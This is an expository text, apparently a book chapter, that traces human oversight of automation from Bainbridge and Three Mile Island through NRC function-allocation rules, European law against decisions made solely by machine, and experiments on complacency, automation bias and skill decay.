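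This led Bainbridge to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Their operators don't get the daily practice that an unreliable system provides, so they have to get it from simulators or by running the plant by hand for part of each shift. Bainbridge offered this as a deduction and wrote "may". It depends on skills fading without practice and on the operator having to take over, so a designer could also avoid the problem by making takeover unnecessary.

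She wrote that a plant should shut down automatically if it can do so cheaply and simply. If a failure develops within seconds, no operator can respond in time, so the automatic response has to be reliable. If engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the process.

Her paper cited mixed evidence on automation. In one experiment, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study, computer advice made results worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. She also expected people to remain in automated systems for reasons other than performance, including public unwillingness to accept high-risk systems without a human. A rule that keeps a person in place for that reason does not help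 the person do the job.

### Three Mile Island

Before Bainbridge wrote, an accident had shown how badly a takeover could go. Early on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened as designed to let out excess pressure, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.

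A light on the control panel went out. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the valve an electrical signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically and forced more water in. The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and thought the whole system was too full. No gauge showed the level in the reactor itself. With more than a hundred alarms going off, they cut back the emergency pumps. The leak continued for over two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

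As humans on the loop, the operators were present, trained and able to overrule the machine, and they used that power to override a correct automatic response. They lacked information about the valve and the water. Blaming only automation or only human error would be misleading, because engineers had also designed the control room.

The accident led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to take up human factors. Its regulations eventually required control rooms to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles". In 1980 the NRC sponsored a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on how to divide control between people and machines.

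### The seven steps of NUREG/CR-3331

The project's contractors had reason to doubt that a rule alone would be enough. In 1979 and 1980 they had reviewed military procurement, where regulations already told designers to allocate functions. They did not find a single case in which designers had done so in an orderly way across a whole system. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control*, thought the main obstacle was the lack of an accepted method. Their report, numbered NUREG/CR-3331, proposed one with seven steps:

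1. Automate any function that regulation or policy requires a machine to do, that would put a person in a hostile environment, or that needs a faster response than a person can give.
2. Give people any function that requires them to develop strategies, detect patterns or trends, or judge meaning and values.
3. Sort the remaining functions by the type of performance they need, and propose the best division of each between person and machine, taking cost and feasibility into account.
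4. Test the proposed human tasks against known human abilities, the limits of the system and the reliability it needs.
5. Ask whether the tasks together make an acceptable job, in which operators have support, feel important and have a reasonable place in the chain of authority.
6. Pass the parts that succeed to the systems engineers, and send the others back to an earlier step.
7. Reconsider any function assigned to a machine that engineers then find they cannot automate.

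The design team applies the first two steps to the whole plant, then to its subsystems, then to parts of those. Pulliam and colleagues wanted the team to include at least one experienced human factors engineer and one design engineer, and to write down its reasons. They also fitted the method into a longer, 26-step design process.

The first three steps resemble a more careful use of the Fitts list, and the method's main addition is the tests that follow. Suppose a team applies the method to emergency cooling at a plant like Three Mile Island. The pumps have to start quickly, so the team automates starting them at step 1. Deciding when to turn them down requires working out what several readings imply about the reactor core, so at step 2 the team gives that decision to the operators. A designer with only a list of human strengths might stop there, but at step 4 the team has to ask whether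 operators could make the decision from the instruments on the panel. They could not do it reliably, because the panel has no gauge for the water level in the reactor and one light shows the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position. The team would have to add instruments or change the allocation, then test again.

Step 5 also addresses Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks, because it makes the team look at the job as a whole. But the two works from 1983 differ on what automation does to people. Pulliam and colleagues defined automation loosely as handing tasks to machines, "thus freeing human operators from vigilance tasks." Bainbridge thought automation left operators with exactly those tasks. The contractors did recognise part of the danger, warning that operators might be unable to monitor events or exercise useful control once designers had automated a function.

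They called allocation an "intractable problem" and left the decisions to expert judgment. They expected their procedure mainly to ensure that designers considered the question in an orderly way.

### What a reviewer checks

The NRC built function allocation into its reviews of new plants with the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), first published in 1994. The document lists the 1983 method among its references but does not require its use. Allocation falls within one of the review's twelve parts, between the study of experience at earlier plants and the detailed analysis of each operator's tasks.

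An applicant has to show how it identified the functions that keep the plant safe, how it assigned each one to people, machines or both, and why. NRC reviewers then check several things:

- The applicant used a structured, documented method, and will keep the analysis up to date until the plant closes.
- Each function has a stated level of automation and a technical reason for it.
- The analysis includes the work of monitoring automatic systems, detecting their failures and taking over from them.
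- The applicant has added up everything it expects of the staff, since tasks that are reasonable separately may interfere with one another.
- Anyone who modifies the plant has considered how the change affects the operators' other duties.

Under the reviewers' guidance, people should sometimes keep a function to avoid boredom or maintain situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. This is closer to Bainbridge's view than to the Fitts list, because it can justify giving a person work that a machine could do.

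The guidance uses five levels of automation instead of ten: manual control, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception, and fully automatic control. Under operation by consent, the automation takes over a function when staff direct it to. Under operation by exception, it runs by itself except in predefined situations that require human action. These two levels resemble levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale but are not equivalent to them. An operator who consents to automatic control of a pump may not approve each later adjustment, and operation by exception need not give anyone a chance to veto an action in advance.

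An applicant may base an allocation on any one of several factors, including existing practice, cost and experience at earlier plants. Keeping an arrangement that has worked is often sensible, but accepting existing practice as a reason weakens the review, because a company can document an old allocation without seriously reconsidering it. The reviewer checks that there is a reason but cannot easily tell whether it came before the decision.

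The current version is Revision 3, from November 2012. In January 2026, the NRC published a companion document, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, which still refers reviewers to Revision 3 for the detailed procedure. NUREG documents are guidance and do not bind applicants by themselves.

Binding law now requires function allocation for some plants. Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Companies can still choose the older licensing routes, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). If they choose Part 53, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, a section of the online federal code (eCFR), requires them to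 describe how they will assign safety functions to human action, automation, or physical features of the plant. It also requires them to give operators a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed, which the crew at Three Mile Island did not have.

The NRC may change its requirements again. In September 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight for both existing plants and new applicants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

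Part 53 also covers plants that their designers expect to control an accident without an operator's help. The company must still have enough licensed operators to monitor a fuelled reactor continually, and they must be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they are working. The company must also run an approved programme to keep them proficient. Operators may spend years monitoring a reactor designed to operate safely without their help, so their ability to step in effectively will depend largely on the quality of that programme.

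## The right not to be judged by a machine alone, 1970 to 1995

Nuclear regulators keep people in the control room in case the plant fails, but European lawmakers began to require human judgment in the 1970s because public offices and companies had started using computers to assess people. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. These laws mostly governed who could keep or see files on people. A French law of 1978 also limited the decisions anyone could base on such files, and a version of that rule later spread across the European Union.

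### What the Tricot commission feared

In the early 1970s the French statistics institute was working on SAFARI, a project that would have given each person a single identifying number across all public files. In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* turned the name into a headline about hunting the French. Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté* that the government renamed the project and set up a commission that, unlike earlier groups of experts, worked in public. It became known as the Tricot commission, after its rapporteur, Bernard Tricot.

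The Commission Informatique et Libertés (1975) looked for existing harm and found little. For example, some private agencies offered to tell employers which workers to distrust, but they did not yet use computerised files. The commission wrote mostly about future risks, because the files were growing quickly and it expected protective measures to take time to work. The health insurance funds alone planned to increase the number of people on their computers from ten million to thirty million.

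One risk came from the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. The commission accepted that computers seldom malfunctioned, but the data might be wrong, or a program's reasoning might be logically consistent but false, biased or unlawful. People would still treat the result as authoritative, and those who had used the computer would usually have an interest in invoking that authority.

The commission also worried that computers would strengthen an existing tendency to sort people into categories. Records of a childhood illness or trouble at school might follow someone for life. The committee that studied banking asked whether the system should leave room for bad customers to have a second chance.

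The commission therefore thought people should use computers to inform and prepare a decision, then exercise their own judgment before making it. It considered leaving a computer to assess human situations an abdication. It made an exception for decisions that had to be automatic, and it saw little danger in work such as payroll, which applies precise rules to objective facts.

The commission did not assume that putting a person at the end of the process would be enough. The last chapter of its report discusses officials who rely on large computer models, such as a model of a city's transport. The responsible official usually cannot analyse the model, and has only common sense with which to question a mass of scientific-looking figures. Power then passes to the specialists who built the model, who could bias it towards the result they prefer without the official knowing. The commission wanted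 these specialists to disclose their data and reasoning. It also wanted people to be able to see and correct the information held about them in a file, including anything the computer had derived from other data. A person could start a challenge by registered letter, and the organisation would have a fixed time to answer, perhaps four months.

### One word in the French law

A text from the Sénat's 1977–78 session criticised the government's bill as aimed less at protecting freedoms than at institutionalising computer processing. It also warned that officials who relied on computers alone might form a stereotyped and false picture of a person.

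The law of 6 January 1978 dealt with that danger in Article 2. If a court decision involved assessing a person's behaviour, the court could not base it on automated processing that described the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions of the same kind could not have such processing as their *sole* basis. Huq describes the clause on administrative decisions as an extension of the rule for courts, but the word "sole" makes it much weaker. On this wording, a judge could not base a sentence on a computer profile even alongside other evidence, but a bank could refuse a loan partly because of one.

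Article 2 regulated the basis of a decision and did not mention a human. The caseworker described earlier, who signs two hundred suspensions a day without opening a file, still counts as in the loop. But if the software profiles claimants' behaviour, the profile is the only basis for each decision, so the arrangement would appear to break the rule.

Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. A person whom a bank had turned down could challenge both the facts the computer had used and how it had reached its result.

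### Article 15 of the 1995 Directive

When the European Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990, it closely followed the French wording for administrative and private decisions but left out the stricter rule for courts. It explained that people had an interest in taking part in decisions that mattered to them. In its view, a person could not influence those decisions if powerful institutions made them solely on the basis of that person's "data shadow".

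In its revised proposal of 1992, the Commission gave a reason closer to the Tricot commission's. It warned that increasingly sophisticated software produced results that seemed objective and beyond dispute, and that a human decision-maker might give them too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. One example was an employer who rejects a jobseeker solely on the results of a computerised psychological test. A cash machine that refuses money to a customer over the credit limit would fall outside the rule, because it does not build a profile of the customer's personality.

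Huq writes that there is little evidence of the concerns behind Article 15, but the Commission's short explanations do state some. In 1990 the Commission worried that people judged by an institution would lose their say in the decision, and in 1992 that the officials making decisions might stop thinking for themselves.

The final Directive required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to a decision that met all of these conditions:

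- It had legal effects for the person or significantly affected them.
- It was based solely on automated processing of data.
- The processing was intended to evaluate personal aspects, such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

The Directive allowed two exceptions. An organisation could make such a decision when entering into or carrying out a contract, if the person got what they had asked for or had suitable safeguards, such as a way to put their point of view. A national law could also authorise such decisions if it laid down safeguards. A lender could therefore approve loans automatically, and could refuse them automatically if applicants had a way to respond. The Directive did not explicitly require whoever heard the applicant to decide the case afresh.

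Governments put the rule into national law in different ways. Italian legislation of 2003, for instance, banned fully automated decisions in judicial proceedings but gave people only a right to object to those made by private bodies. The right seems to have had little practical effect. Huq mentions only one court decision that touched on it, a German ruling that it did not cover credit-scoring systems.

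### Lawyers and engineers

The Commission's 1992 warning closely resembles what psychologists call automation bias, which means following a machine's advice instead of weighing the evidence. But the main experiments on it came later in the 1990s, so the drafters could not have relied on them. They could have used Mackworth's vigilance studies or Bainbridge's 1983 paper, but the Commission's explanation of the rule cites neither.

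The Tricot commission wrote eight years before Bainbridge. In the introduction to its report, the commission says it consulted civil servants, unions, employers, lawyers, notaries and computer professionals. It mentions no ergonomists, although French-speaking ergonomists had had a professional society since 1963. An individual drafter may have known the engineers' research, but nothing in these explanations shows this.

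The two groups also had different ideas about why people defer to computers. Bainbridge's operator is supposed to check the computer but lacks the means. The Tricot commission thought people would often find the computer's authority convenient, as when an employer tells a rejected candidate that the computer decided. Better displays and more training can help an operator who wants to check, but they do little when an employer benefits from not checking.

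Jones argues that European law gave people a right to a human in the loop to protect their dignity, whereas American law promoted full automation because it treated computers as fair and objective. American credit law offers some support for this view. Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has allowed lenders to consider an applicant's age in a statistically sound scoring system, within limits, but has given loan officers who rely on their own judgment less freedom to consider it. The contrast is not absolute, however. Huq points out that in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score could not be the determining factor in whether an offender could safely be supervised in the community.

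If tests showed that the software made fewer mistakes without a person involved, a system designer would have a good reason to remove the person. Someone who wants to protect dignity would not accept that reason, just as few people would accept convictions without a trial even if a computer had proved good at identifying the guilty.

Yet Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, argues that lawmakers have repeated the mistake Bainbridge saw in designers. Lawmakers focus on what the machine can do and then insert or remove a human, without considering how the person and the machine depend on each other. This can leave the value they set out to protect less secure. Jones includes the European right among five case studies. The criticism applies even if the aim is dignity, because an employee who has no time to read an applicant's file does not show the applicant any respect by reviewing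 the decision.

### What a person might be owed

"Dignity" is too vague to settle what a law should require, so it helps to consider what somebody might want. Suppose a company rejects a jobseeker for scoring low on a computerised personality test.

The jobseeker might object that the score reflects how other people with similar answers have performed. A manager could consider something the test does not cover, such as the jobseeker having taken it in a second language. The Commission Informatique et Libertés argued more generally that automation follows a model, and is fully fair only if the model and its variants can deal with every case.

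The jobseeker might also want the decision to come from someone who is responsible for it. The jobseeker or a court can ask a manager who made the decision to defend it. If no person made it, the company can blame the software, and the software's supplier can blame the way the company set it up.

Finally, the jobseeker might want to contest the result. That requires access to the data and the reasoning, and a person with the authority to change the outcome rather than only explain it.

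These arguments support a right to human attention, but not necessarily before the first decision. The company could let the software decide and then offer a prompt and serious hearing to anyone rejected. A later hearing is a poor substitute when the harm is immediate, as when a benefits office stops a family's money. In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Bhorat argues for a broader, though still qualified, right.

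### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, focusing on government decisions in areas such as welfare and bail. People design every machine-learning system and choose its data, so almost no decision is free of human involvement. The right therefore means something only if it requires a person to step in after the software has classified someone. Huq doubts that this person would make things better.

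The hardest case for this view is Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a right of review would be open to everyone, including people whom the software had correctly refused, and some of them would win benefits they did not qualify for. Wealth, education or class might be a better predictor of who appealed than the merits of the case, and reviewers could not easily tell honest claimants from dishonest ones. Human review could then add more errors than it removed.

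Huq's direct evidence comes from studies in which probation officers overrode a risk-assessment tool and made its predictions less accurate overall. Huq also notes that differences between federal judges grew, and in some places almost doubled, after the US Supreme Court gave them more freedom in 2005 to depart from sentencing guidelines. This evidence is weaker because it shows that judges disagreed more, not that they made more mistakes.

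Huq also questions whether a human decision is more dignified. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine their failings for a few minutes, and may prefer a machine that does not seem to judge them. That is a good reason not to force anyone to see an official, but it is not a reason to stop people from asking for one.

Huq answers the complaint that software judges people as members of a group by pointing out that human judgment relies on generalisations too. Generalisations are a reasonable basis for prediction, but they are harder to justify as a basis for blame. Huq adapts an example about a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who guesses that the screen is blue without looking will usually be right, but would make the same guess if it were another colour. A penalty based on that kind of evidence would not deter anyone, because it would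 not depend on what the person had done. Huq accepts this point but thinks it has limited force, because governments mostly use machine learning to predict.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. The software would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common industry standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Testing and audits would check the whole system for faults. Huq would not use machines for moral judgments or where there is no sound outcome to predict. Huq also acknowledges that many of the tools governments use are highly flawed.

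One correction to the software can help everyone it assesses, so this approach could prevent many more errors than individual appeals. But it offers Taylor little, because a system that is accurate overall can still have the wrong information about her, and an audit might not find it before she needs somewhere to live. Huq accepts this, arguing that it matters whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake in her case. The right to correct one's data, which the Tricot commission proposed in 1975, would help her more directly. It requires somebody to check the disputed record but not to make the whole decision again, and it is compatible with regular audits.

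### The clerk who cannot change anything

A person can also appear to be deciding when no person is. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues separate appearance from reality, which gives four possibilities:

| | A person can affect the outcome | No person can affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to be involved** | A judge hears a case | A clerk announces a decision but cannot change it |
| **No person seems to be involved** | Workers read receipts that customers think software is scanning | A machine draws lottery numbers |

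In one example, a clerk at a motor vehicle office turns away a driver whose insurance card is on a phone instead of on paper. Because the clerk is human, the driver expects that a good argument might work, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues see some value in a human presence without power over the decision. Many people think a dying patient should hear the prognosis from a person, even one who had no part in making it. A care robot that seems human may also comfort someone who is ill. In these cases the human manner is part of the service, and the patient is not relying on it to reverse a decision.

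The danger is greater when someone needs to challenge the outcome, as with the benefits letter that carries the name of a caseworker who never read it. Voters may also believe that an agency has kept human judgment when it has kept only its counter staff. Conversely, social media users who think software removed their posts when human moderators did will demand changes to the wrong part of the system.

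Article 15 gave organisations an incentive to create this appearance, because they could claim that a decision was not based "solely" on automated processing once an employee had handled it. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, addressed the problem in a 2014 study, thirty-six years after Article 2 became law. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, the study recommended confirming that human intervention must be real and not merely formal, so that the French ban would be effective.

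## Experiments on people who supervise automation, 1988 to 2000

While European lawmakers were drafting Article 15, psychologists began running experiments on people who supervise automation, mostly in simulated cockpits and often with NASA funding. By 2000 they had measured how often people miss a failure, follow a wrong instruction or struggle to take over, and tested several remedies.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) used "out-of-the-loop performance problem" to mean the difficulty people have taking over a task after watching a machine do it. They listed several possible causes, including lost skill, poor vigilance, complacency, changes in the feedback people receive, and a shift from working things out to just watching. A remedy that addresses one of these causes may not address another.

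### Losing track of the situation

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew may have meant to set the autopilot to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In a different mode, nearly the same entry made it descend at 3,300 feet a minute, which was far steeper.

The engineer Mica Endsley included the crash in a 2000 presentation on automation and situation awareness. She divides situation awareness into perception, understanding and prediction. A pilot who reads the number correctly but mistakes feet per minute for degrees has perceived it without understanding it.

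In 1988 Endsley published a way to measure how well operators understand the current situation. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions, such as which aircraft is climbing or which will need a new course. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's records. Because the screens are blank, operators cannot look up the answers, so their scores reflect what they knew when the simulation stopped.

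Endsley and Kiris applied it to students making decisions about a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. They tested five arrangements, in which the student decided alone, received recommendations, approved the program's choices, could veto them, or left everything to the program. Then the program failed and the students had to decide for themselves.

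Students who had left everything to the program took longer over their first decisions than those who had worked by hand. They had generally seen the relevant information but understood it less well. The intermediate arrangements did less damage, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the damage was the shift from active to passive processing. Their result is the main early evidence for having a person choose among options. But the participants were students doing a single task, and the measured harm was delay, which matters much more in an aircraft than in an office where people have a week to decide.

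In a second experiment, Endsley and David Kaber separated four parts of a task: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked at different levels of automation in a simulation where they had to deal with moving targets before time ran out. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that people gained most from having the computer carry out the actions while the automation worked, but that this arrangement made recovery harder after a failure.

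When the computer selected the option, however, situation awareness was higher and workload lower. A designer would expect the opposite from the first experiment. People who don't have to choose may have more attention left for understanding the situation, at least when they are still busy with the rest of the task. Performance was also worse when the human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Keeping a person involved can therefore help or hurt, depending on which part of the work they keep.

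### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) made the first direct measurement of complacency in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They ran two experiments with forty people on a desktop flight simulator. In the first, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

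For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the changing system detected about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33% for those with the constant system. The difference appeared after roughly twenty minutes.

Some people in the steady condition had a system that missed almost half of all malfunctions, so too much trust in a highly reliable system cannot fully explain the poor monitoring. People in this condition seem to have settled into a routine that didn't include checking the gauges. In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not the system's reliability changed.

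The people in the 1993 experiment neglected the gauges because other work competed for their attention, whereas Norman Mackworth's observers had lost attention with nothing to do but watch. Shorter shifts might help observers like Mackworth's, but a busy supervisor may need fewer other duties.

Handing the task back to the supervisor from time to time is a more practical way to keep them alert than making a safety system erratic. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave participants ten minutes of manual control in the middle of the session. The participants were better at detecting failures afterwards.

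### Automation bias

Complacency concerns how much people check the machine, while automation bias concerns what they do with its advice. Automation bias can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not alert them to it. It can also lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

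The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested both on 80 students in a simulated flight, which she describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students tracked a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

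Each student faced 100 events. The aid was right about 88, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events among the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |
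| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six wrong instructions. They could have avoided each mistake by looking at an instrument that they knew to be accurate and that was on the same screen.

The aid still increased the total number of correct responses, with about eleven more where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. The students were better off with it if every mistake is equally serious, but better off without it if a mistake on an event where the aid failed is more than about twice as serious as other mistakes. Readers cannot tell from an average accuracy score which case applies.

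The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of those instructions, although Skitka interpreted the pattern in the opposite way, concluding that people with the most faith in the aid made the fewest errors. The correlation does not establish whether doubt led students to check the aid or checking gave them reasons to doubt it. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

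#### Pilots

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that the experimenters had planted in the flight tasks, although they had more experience than students and more at stake.

The experimenters set up a commission error with a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that would accompany a real fire. None of these supported the warning, yet virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. A pilot might defend the shutdown as a precaution, since an airliner can fly with one engine off. But when asked to explain the decision, pilots were likely to "remember" indications of fire that had never appeared.

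An operator may therefore give a sincere but false answer when an investigator asks whether the other evidence agreed with the computer. Records of what the operator opened or looked at are better evidence of checking than the operator's own account. The same caution applies to officials who review decisions about people.

#### Remedies that worked and remedies that failed

A common response to this kind of error is to add a second person. In Skitka's next experiment, 144 students used the same simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for noticing events. In training, the experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

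Neither a second crew member nor the "Verify" prompt made a measurable difference to either kind of error, and the order to check every instruction had no reliable effect. Only training about the errors themselves helped. It reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed, out of six, from 3.84 in the ordinary group to 2.59, but had no effect on omissions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the comparison between crews and individuals, with the same conclusions.

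The trained group still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. It is understandable that training did not reduce omissions, because people can check an instruction they see on the screen, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses an event.

The result for pairs undermines the assumption that two busy people, each able to rely on the aid and on the other, will check twice as carefully as one. It does not show that a second person is always useless. The co-pilot in each pair also had to do 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for radio and navigation work. A second reviewer with no other duties might have caught more, as the 1993 gauge experiment suggests.

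Holding people accountable had mixed results. In the study of pilots, it did not significantly change performance. Pilots who privately felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported a clearer benefit among students, who made fewer errors when held accountable for accuracy or for overall performance. The results may differ because airline pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter can add little. On either result, naming someone as responsible is a weak safeguard unless that person feels responsible.

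### Skill decay

A person can notice a failure, understand it, reject the computer's advice and still lack the skill to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that operators lose their skills without practice, but experiments lasting an hour or two could not test this because skills take months or years to decay.

Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, later tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Their skills at scanning the instruments and flying by hand were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) described the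 finding as a loss of the critical thinking pilots need in unexpected situations.

This finding partly corrects Bainbridge, who had expected physical skill to fade as well. It also suggests that the usual remedy, more hand-flying, is incomplete. A pilot who steers by hand while a computer handles all the navigation is practising the skill that lasts best. The office equivalent would be a supervisor clicking through the manual screens while the software still does the assessment.

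### Billings and human-centred automation

Charles Billings, a physician and aviation researcher at NASA Ames, tried to turn this kind of evidence into principles that a cockpit designer could apply. He published them in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) and developed them in later reports and a book. They form a chain of reasoning:

1. The pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight.
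2. A person cannot fairly be responsible for something outside their control, so the pilot must be in command.
3. A commander who takes no part in the flight cannot command it effectively, so the pilot must be involved.
4. Nobody can take a useful part without knowing what is going on, so the pilot must be informed.

Billings also required that the pilot be able to monitor the automation. This is possible only if the automation behaves predictably, because otherwise the pilot cannot tell a fault from normal behaviour. The automation should monitor the pilot as well, since people also make mistakes, and each should know what the other is trying to do. In 1951 Fitts and his colleagues had proposed machines that check people, but Billings wanted checking in both directions.

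The first two steps are about fairness and law. They start from aviation rules, which hold the captain responsible, and an engineer could reject the conclusion by arguing that the manufacturer should be responsible instead. Accuracy first matters in the third step, where the experiments become relevant. Endsley and Kiris found that people made decisions more slowly after full automation, which supports the claim that a commander needs to be involved.

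The fourth step is necessary but far from enough to guarantee good decisions. Skitka's students had gauges in front of them that they knew were accurate, and followed the aid anyway. Information helps only people who look at it and are willing to act on it. Billings's principles also do not specify how much involvement is enough. A captain is involved in some sense whether setting a destination, approving each change of altitude or holding the controls.

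### The air traffic panel's answer

In the mid-1990s the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, set up a panel on automation in air traffic control. Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, chaired the panel, and its second report, *The Future of Air Traffic Control*, appeared in 1998.

Like Billings, the panel thought a person should keep authority over safety. But it asked how much automation suited each kind of work, instead of deriving a general duty to involve the controller. It favoured a high level of automation for collecting, combining and displaying information. It would also let a computer choose and act where there was little uncertainty or risk. For riskier and less certain decisions, the panel thought automation should at most suggest a preferred option.

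The low-risk group would usually include passing an aircraft from one controller's sector to the next on a quiet afternoon, but not deciding which of two aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. For that decision, a computer could calculate several safe turns and recommend one, but the controller would choose.

The panel's concern with recovery from failures does not depend on who is legally responsible. Suppose new software lets controllers handle twice as many aircraft in the same airspace. If it fails, they have less time before two aircraft come into conflict, because the aircraft are closer together. They also need more time to respond, because they have been following the traffic less closely. Automation can therefore leave a controller formally in command but unable to intervene effectively.

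The panel's advice is easier to apply than Billings's because it separates tasks by risk. But for risky decisions, it limits automation to almost exactly the role it had in Skitka's experiment, where a computer recommended an action and a person decided whether to take it. That limit may protect the controller's awareness without reducing automation bias. A designer who follows the panel still needs to give the controller a reason and enough time to examine the recommendation.

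### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two other researchers looked for an overall pattern by combining the results of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to improve performance when it worked but worsen performance when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

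The experiments measured different things, from reaction times to the accuracy of decisions, so their results could not be averaged directly. Instead, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by result, counting a difference in results only if it was statistically significant. They compared the two rankings with a measure that runs from +1, when the orders are the same, to −1, when they are opposite.

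The average was +0.51 for routine performance, so more automation generally went with better results, but −0.34 for performance after people had to resume the task by hand. Situation awareness also tended to fall, with an average of −0.29. Of the eleven experiments that measured it, only five found a loss, four found no effect, and two, including Endsley and Kaber's, found an improvement.

The trade-off looked much sharper in experiments that compared automation that helps people understand a situation with automation that helps choose or carry out an action. In those experiments, the figure for performance after failure was −0.90. This is the best-known support for keeping people involved in choosing, but it is thin, because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from the laboratory of two of the researchers. The rankings also show only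 that people usually did worse after more automation, not whether they were slightly slower or dangerously wrong.

### Trained operators in a realistic plant

Most of the participants were students. Greg Jamieson, an engineer, and Gyrd Skraaning, a psychologist, doubted that the results applied to professional crews. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they traced their doubts to a series of nuclear simulator studies that began in 1997. They argued in a reply to a critic that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so a designer cannot deduce how people will perform in a power station from their performance on a small laboratory task.

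Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then analysed an experiment with licensed operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* compared a manual arrangement with three degrees of automation in a computer system that guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief equipment. In some tests a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation did not handle the failure significantly worse, and they scored better on a measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

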